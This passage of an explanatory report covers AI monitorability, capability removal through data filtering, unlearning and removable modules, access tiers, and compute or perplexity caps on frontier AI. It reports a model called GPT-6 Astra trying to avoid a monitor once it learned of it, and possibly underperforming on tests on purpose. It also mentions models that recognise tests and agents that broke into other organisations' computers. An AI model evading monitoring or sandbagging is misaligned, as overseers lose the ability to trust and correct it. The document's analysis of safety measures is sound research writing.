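*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds evidence from three other training methods, one of which does reward the model according to a monitor's judgements. Monitorability generally improved across several models and monitors, though by varying amounts, and the paper's two scores sometimes gave conflicting results for the same task. Monitor-based rewards succeeded here, but they might eventually teach a stronger model to satisfy the monitor without becoming more open.

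Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works on a model as capable as Astra. Anwar and colleagues used controlled examples and open models, and they say researchers still need to test whether the gains survive later training and deliberate attempts to evade monitoring. Their method makes a model more inclined to write down what determines its answer, which helps because much of Astra's decline came from short or uninformative reasoning. But it does not reduce what the model can do without writing, so monitoring for harmful tasks within that range still depends on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down.

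## Experiments on removing dangerous capabilities

Monitoring is weakest for harmful tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Removing dangerous abilities could help with these tasks, because a developer doesn't need to catch a model using an ability it lacks.

### Filtering, unlearning and refusal

Developers can filter text about a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can also try unlearning, which adjusts a finished model's weights until it does badly on the subject. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline requests for it. A filtered or unlearned model will probably give a wrong answer to a technical question about a dangerous virus, while a model with refusal training may be able to answer but decline.

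A filtered model and an unlearned one can score equally badly on a test but differ in what their weights contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes an argument that safety training mostly puts a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Unlearning often leaves knowledge in place too. Researchers have repeatedly found that knowledge that seemed to be gone came back after a little further training, sometimes when nobody was trying to restore it. A low score after unlearning is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

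Removing dangerous capabilities matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also check requests and answers. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. As harmless "proxy" knowledge, they used facts about dual-use biology that overlap with what a weapons maker would need.

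The filter had two stages. A language model extracted a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and software searched the training data for them. About 92% of documents passed this check and stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then assess whether the remaining documents were about the subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

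The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter deleted every document that failed the term check, without using the classifier, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. The weak filter did the same for the main training but used the classifier in a short final stage, where it removed about 5% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, or roughly 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

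The standard test, WMDP-Bio, can overstate what a model knows about biology. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

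The gap survived up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject (about 300 million tokens), more than ten times what the rival methods withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

The protection is modest in absolute terms, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the model's original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing it costs less than $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount of training is small but expect the text to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000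 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. If they are right, a filter protects a published model mainly because good training material is scarce, and it would do little against a group that has such material.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on data with no viral proteins. The ordinary model's predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale between the smallest and largest sizes, while the filtered model's improved by only 0.071. The two improved almost equally for other proteins. However, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter made hardly any difference for some families.

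Further training restored the lost performance in the largest model for about $80. By the usual rule of thumb, this used less than half a percent of the compute needed to train the model originally. The cost rose with model size, but almost anyone could afford it.

### Filtering parts of documents

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on English documents, still picked up basic French from scattered quotations.

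Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled every token in the training data as wanted or unwanted. The stronger version of their method replaces each unwanted token with a blank marker, and the model is never trained to predict that token. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

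Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The factor of 7,000 is larger than the range of compute their models covered, so it must be partly extrapolated, and the exact number deserves less weight than the large difference between the methods. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects.

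Some researchers have worried that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse, a token-filtered model only has to recognise that the material is unfamiliar.

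Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, but this makes the model worse at everything. Testing each new filter is slow because it requires training another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists expense, errors and slow feedback as the main difficulties of curating training data.

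### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another way to cope with bad labels is to let the model learn the dangerous material only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside a small share of a network's units for this. When the model trained on text labelled as dangerous, only those units changed. When it trained on text known to be harmless, the software switched those units off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved units to zero.

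Text without a clear label could change the whole network. In practice, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved units, probably because they were already handling that subject. The method therefore tolerates missed documents better than filtering does. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted knowledge, filtering became much less effective as soon as a few Spanish stories were left in the training data. The method with reserved units lost effectiveness more slowly.

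Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Learning everything else took about 6% more compute. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed 13 million.

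Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch any combination of modules on or off after a single training run. Filtering would need a separate run for each combination, so for five combinations the method uses a fifth of the training compute.

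The researchers measured performance as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same result. In a test on children's stories, models with the modules scored 94% on general performance, slightly below the 96% for filtered models. Performance was 95% on topics whose modules stayed on. On one topic whose module was off, it fell to 61%, compared with 65% after filtering. A model can score far above zero on an unfamiliar topic because it can predict much of a story from its general grasp of stories.

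In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained on realistic data, the loss on removed subjects grew with model size while the loss on everything else stayed small. Removal also held up better than unlearning when the researchers trained the models further, but they used only about half a million tokens. They expect much more training would partly restore the abilities, as it does in filtered models.

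### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering and removable modules require a developer to plan ahead and train from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make removal last in an existing model. Their experiments help explain why unlearning fails.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Its weights had evidently kept something useful for learning Korean that no test of its outputs would have revealed. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

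Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and many companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning a subject first and then distilling the result into a new network, which learns the behaviour without inheriting the leftovers. Since this costs nearly as much as training again, they also tried starting from a partly damaged copy:

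starting weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

*α* sets how much of the old network to destroy, and *β* sets the strength of the noise. If *α* is 0, the copy is undamaged and the hidden knowledge survives. As *α* approaches 1, less of the old network remains, so the removal is more durable but repairing the copy takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as perfect filtering and used 60% to 80% of the compute. The researchers had to label only about 0.01% of the training data.

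The method reduced general ability more in Google's Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by 4.88%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A large developer could test that explanation, though the compute would be expensive.

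*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds removable parts to models that have already been trained. The method requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. It adds copies of the experts that the router uses more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. Further training updates only these new experts on dangerous text and only the old experts on ordinary text. The old experts, no longer trained on the dangerous subject, gradually lose what they had learned about it. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a little conventional unlearning to remove the dangerous knowledge that remains.

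Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio before removal and 32.4% after it. A further 250 million tokens of ordinary training raised the score to 42.8%. With the best of nine unlearning methods, the same training raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%. Deleting the new experts changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points.

This is the largest model in any of these experiments, and the result is promising for developers who want to improve a model before releasing it. But Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for the further training, so that they can absorb dangerous material in the data, and delete them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version won't have those experts, so further training might restore the dangerous knowledge more quickly than these figures suggest.

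### Search tools and general skills

An agent can look up facts that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but none of the defences worked in every test.

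O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information by searching gains little from having the model find it. This is a fair point about misuse by people, but it is less reassuring about an agent acting on its own, because the agent can use whatever it finds.

A model that looks information up leaves a record of doing so. Rathi and Radford also expect an advanced model with no background in a subject to reason about it at length in its chain of thought, which would give a monitor more reasoning to inspect. They did not test this, but if they are right, removing knowledge would make a model more transparent, much as limiting the computation in each forward pass does.

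A strong model may also infer some missing facts from what remains, as Bostrom suspected in his example about peptide chemistry. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that language models can piece together knowledge from scattered hints in their training data. It leaves open whether models could gain dangerous abilities from text that a filter has approved.

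The hardest abilities to remove are those with both good and bad uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. Finding a flaw in a program in order to fix it involves most of the same work as finding one to exploit. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from research papers on the subject, but the rest of the network still trained on ordinary code in most programming languages. Removing the skill of programming itself would mean removing most of that code, which would defeat much of the purpose of building the agent. The same problem arises with planning and persuasion. A general limit, such as a cap on training compute, would restrict useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

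Filtering also works poorly against tendencies, as opposed to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to make toxic. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe pictures when the training set contained none that the filter had labelled unsafe, and that later training on safe pictures alone made this more common.

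Filtering is thus better suited to stopping a model from helping with a biological weapon than to stopping it from deceiving its developers. Rathi and Radford mention an intermediate option they did not try, which is to leave out text about safety tests and monitoring. This could help, because information about a monitor sometimes led GPT-6 Astra to try to avoid it. An agent with internet access might still find the omitted information online.

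### Limiting who can use an ability

When an ability is too useful to delete, a developer can restrict it to certain users. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer wouldn't have to train twice from scratch, because most of the effect of filtering comes early in training and the developer can add the missing material later. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping sensitive facts out of the model and giving trusted users access to a database of them. Roland and colleagues' modules would let a company run one model and switch abilities on for each customer.

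In 2026, the leading companies restricted access to dangerous capabilities without removing them. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group. Anthropic released a single model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Such arrangements keep the model fully useful to people who defend computer networks or study diseases, and the company can tighten or relax them without retraining.

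These limits restrict users but leave the model's abilities intact, so they work only while people reach the model through the company's own systems. A blog post about the filtering study, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, makes this point about suppressing knowledge in general. Anyone who obtained stolen or published weights would therefore have the model's full abilities. Access tiers also depend on the company choosing its trusted users well and noticing when one of them misuses the model.

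Measures that only withhold abilities from the public offer the least protection against misbehavior by the model itself. Developers run their most capable systems internally before anyone else gets them, sometimes with safeguards switched off for testing, and an agent that misbehaves at that stage has every ability the company later withholds.

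## Policy designs for capping compute and requiring readability

Companies that withhold abilities in this way do so voluntarily and can stop when a rival pulls ahead. Other proposals would bind every developer through a law, treaty or joint commitment. Most measure training compute, because a government can estimate it before a model exists and because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The newest proposals measure the trained model instead.

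### Caps on training and running

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes capping compute at 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to stop developers from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, while leaving them free to build powerful tools. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three traits strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

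The cap on speed is loose, at a thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate for the human brain. By the usual rule of thumb, it would let a model with 100 billion parameters produce 500 million tokens per second, far more than any single conversation needs. The cap would affect only enormous numbers of copies working together, and regulators would have to decide when many copies count as one system.

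Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a much stricter design in November 2025. Under their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so nobody could legally repeat even that run, though people could still use existing applications. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, partly because better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

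### Thresholds that trigger duties

Laws passed so far do not cap compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but exceeding the threshold does not by itself bar the developer from training or releasing it.

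California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers above it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety tests when they release a model, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, also used this threshold to require reports to the federal government.

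The table compares these lines. Its last column assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip most often used as a reference, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, about 40% of its maximum.

| Training compute | Where the line appears | What happens above it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Monitoring | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban | 320 |
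| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and reporting | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | Published safety plans and incident reports | 32,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's proposal | Ban | 320,000 |

The draft treaty would therefore ban models with a tenth of the compute at which the EU begins to ask for extra tests.

Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining once took 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably gave a better model. Developers now also spend compute on generating training text, on models that score other models' answers, and on distillation. Regulators often leave this compute out of a model's training total, even though it improves the final model.

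Recent figures from Anthropic raise a more immediate problem for the American thresholds. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less. California also counts later training of the same model, so the legal totals could be higher. But if McCandlish's figures are close to the legal totals, most of a leading developer's new models fall below the threshold that two states chose to identify frontier models, and Aguirre's cap would not have restricted them either.

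In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might regulate models in use, Ansari (2026) found that none of the thresholds attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model. He suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, but it is well established that these methods can reduce the training compute needed. Caputo (2025) made a similar case in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when he thought that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI has since reported large gains from pretraining, which undermines that part of his argument, but the gap in the law that he identified remains.

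### Pachocki's proposal for limits on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how well their models predict text, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

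Pachocki published the pretraining losses, or log-perplexities, of OpenAI's models, which companies normally keep secret. He measured them on OpenAI's own code, held out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's newest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (geometric mean) the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 44%.

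Pachocki associates these seemingly small changes with large differences in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, the model's answers to open problems in mathematics became, in his word, "groundbreaking". He expects more such differences in ability between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

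A limit on perplexity would apply to the result of pretraining, however little compute the developer used, so better algorithms would not loosen it as they loosen a compute cap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a personal comment from a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki worries most about AI systems that improve pretraining themselves. He thinks a burst of such discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. A perplexity limit might also slow the growth of silent reasoning, though perplexity and silent reasoning are only loosely linked.

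Companies would first have to make their figures comparable. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000-byte text. One developer's software splits the text into 250 tokens, so its model's loss per token is 0.8. The other's splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its model's loss per token is 1.0. A minimum of 0.9 would stop the first model and allow the second, although they predict the text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested dividing the total loss by the size of the text in bytes, which removes this difference. Microsoft has already reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. That comparison is fair because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and the two companies split text in the same way.

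The choice of test text also affects the results. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on, and a company that trained mainly on novels could look weaker than it was. An agreed set of texts would help if it stayed out of every company's training data.

Perplexity also can't reach its theoretical minimum, because nobody can predict every word of a text, and the lowest achievable value is unknown. If that value were 0.60 on OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.65 to 0.625 would remove half. A schedule that lowered the limit in equal steps would then permit larger and larger improvements in the models.

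Pachocki named no first limit and no date. Reuters noted that he also did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Choosing the number would be hard. As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve, so developers would have to set a limit without knowing which abilities lie just beyond it. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This objection matters little for a safety limit, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

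### Anthropic's objections

Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool, and described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which made language models good at programming and solving problems. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's older models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests of ability. The technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

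| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This objection is correct, and Pachocki had listed it, which is one reason he wanted measurements besides perplexity. How much it matters depends on where progress comes from. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's curve, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have restrained developers very little in that period. The curve has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. A loss limit would therefore restrain developers more now than in 2024, until they found other ways to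 improve their models.

Kaplan also worried that companies could, with almost no effort, make their loss look worse without weakening their models. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Compute is easier to audit because chips and power stations are physical objects.

Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model with the wrong aims. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its automated tests also found less misaligned behaviour in models with more pretraining. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for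 Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The sample is small, and Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result. The bigger models may score lower partly because they are better at recognising the test.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but add how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to satisfy by changing one number, but some of its tests depend on the model doing its best, and GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. Loss is probably harder for a model to fake, since pretraining penalises every bad prediction.

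Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had outlined similar legislation a few days earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks depend on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Under his proposal, an agency could block the training or use of a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Like Pachocki, he gives no specific values.

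His most specific suggestion is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. The rule would apply to models that a company uses only internally, which access tiers and release rules do not cover. Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei presents as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

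### How anyone would check

To enforce a compute cap, a regulator can start by counting chips. A few companies design nearly all the advanced ones, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips they find in data centres, checking a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips in a declared data centre were missing or altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. To find undeclared data centres, governments would have to rely on satellite images, electricity records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

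Lower compute caps are harder to enforce. Aguirre's training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP concerns only a few enormous sites, while 320 H100 chips, which fit in one room, could reach the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. MIRI's researchers would therefore require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer keeps the full training record, and an inspector reruns a few randomly chosen segments of the training to check that each leads from one fingerprint to the next. If they all do, the record is probably genuine, and the inspector can use it to add up the compute. Other designs, including one that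 Aguirre favours, would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence. All these mechanisms would have to withstand attacks by a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip, which is a much harder test than ordinary computer security has to pass.

Models in use are harder to supervise than training runs because a provider handles huge numbers of small requests. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting model use. He rated fifteen "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, though it may still fall short of what a regulator would need. He found that this rating holds when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Further training also removes safeguards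 built into the model, although controls on the surrounding platform can survive.

Ansari assigned the twenty ratings alone. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. One of those two was chain-of-thought monitoring, which the readability half of this strategy depends on most. The ratings also cover only large commercial providers, not models that people run on their own computers. Checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy in a way that counting chips does not.

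A perplexity limit would need a different kind of inspection. An outside inspector would have to test the model before reinforcement learning, on text the developer had never seen, and confirm that the company went on to use that same model. Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier company, with access much like an employee's, and they could do this. Counting chips would still be useful, because a company could train a different model from the one it declared.

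### Requiring models to stay readable

Compute thresholds don't measure whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Pachocki's proposal connects compute to readability, because his example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Under such an agreement, developers would have to improve oversight before they could build more powerful models.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) go further and argue that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability, meaning how well people can examine a system. They begin with the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and focus on accountability. Investigators normally establish responsibility partly by finding out what somebody knew and intended. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent may be its written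 reasoning and the record of its actions. If neither explains what happened, it will be harder for a court to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and harder for the developer to fix the cause.

Existing law does not go that far. The AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. A developer with limited knowledge of the model's internal steps could meet this requirement by providing good documentation.

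Legislators could go further and regulate the model's design, either by banning latent reasoning or by setting a maximum opaque serial depth. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily from the model's code, but the rule would not guarantee readable text. Legislators could instead require a minimum score on tests like OpenAI's, which measure something closer to what an overseer needs, though scores depend on the monitor and the tasks. A rule that each new model must be at least as easy to monitor as the last would have kept OpenAI from releasing Astra as it was, even though Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most tests. Supporters might think that fair, but it would have deprived users of a better model and some defenders of computer networks of a useful tool.

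According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier models did. He still thinks more capable monitors can track specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as escapes from a test environment. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations after reading another model's reasoning, which is a reason to test this view before relying on it.

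One advantage of a legal duty over a voluntary one is that every developer would have to accept the monitorability tax, so none would lose customers to rivals that avoid it.

### The argument over restraint

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, treats restraint as one of three things a society needs to develop AI safely, along with progress on safety techniques and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. Without restraint, an accurate warning achieves little because developers carry on regardless. Pachocki and Amodei focus more on timing, arguing that capabilities are improving faster than the means of controlling them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also mentions continuing warnings from industry employees that the newest models are becoming too powerful to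 control and learning to trick their overseers. These employees know the systems well, but their warnings alone can't show how likely a disaster is.

Slowing AI down would delay its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that began his campaign, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. But if the alternative were some chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than 0.075 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who take extinction seriously will accept long delays. A delay is only worthwhile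 if it makes AI safer, though, and critics of a given cap can fairly ask how it would do that.

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Amodei's exception for safety work is one way to reconcile this need for defence with caution. The exception would need careful drafting because much research on making a model reliable also makes it more capable.

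Limits could also concentrate power. A government that tracks every large cluster and decides who may train on it gains considerable control over an important technology, and companies that are already ahead may be able to comply more easily than newcomers. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which would exempt smaller ones until they catch up. Supporters of limits can point out that a race without them also concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to compete. The objection is strongest against strict caps, because a lower threshold requires the authorities to monitor more people. MIRI's treaty, which would require registration above 16 chips, would extend to universities and ordinary businesses.

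The remaining problem is rivals who refuse to take part. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He would use export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres so that companies in democratic countries could slow down without losing their lead. MIRI's researchers would bring China into the agreement from the start. In the United States, Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. But an American ban could not bind a Chinese developer, and Ansari's ratings suggest that nobody could yet verify how an uncooperative state runs its models. For now, an international limit would have to rely mainly on controlling and counting chips.

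## Trend data on how long a compute cap would hold

How long a compute cap keeps a given ability out of reach depends mainly on how fast developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60 times, partly because the researchers measured different things.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

If training becomes 3 times more efficient in a year, a model of the same ability takes a third as much compute to train a year later. Nobody can observe this rate directly, because developers rarely retrain an old design at a new scale. Researchers infer it from the release dates, training compute and test results of existing models. Companies often keep the compute secret, so researchers often have to estimate that too.

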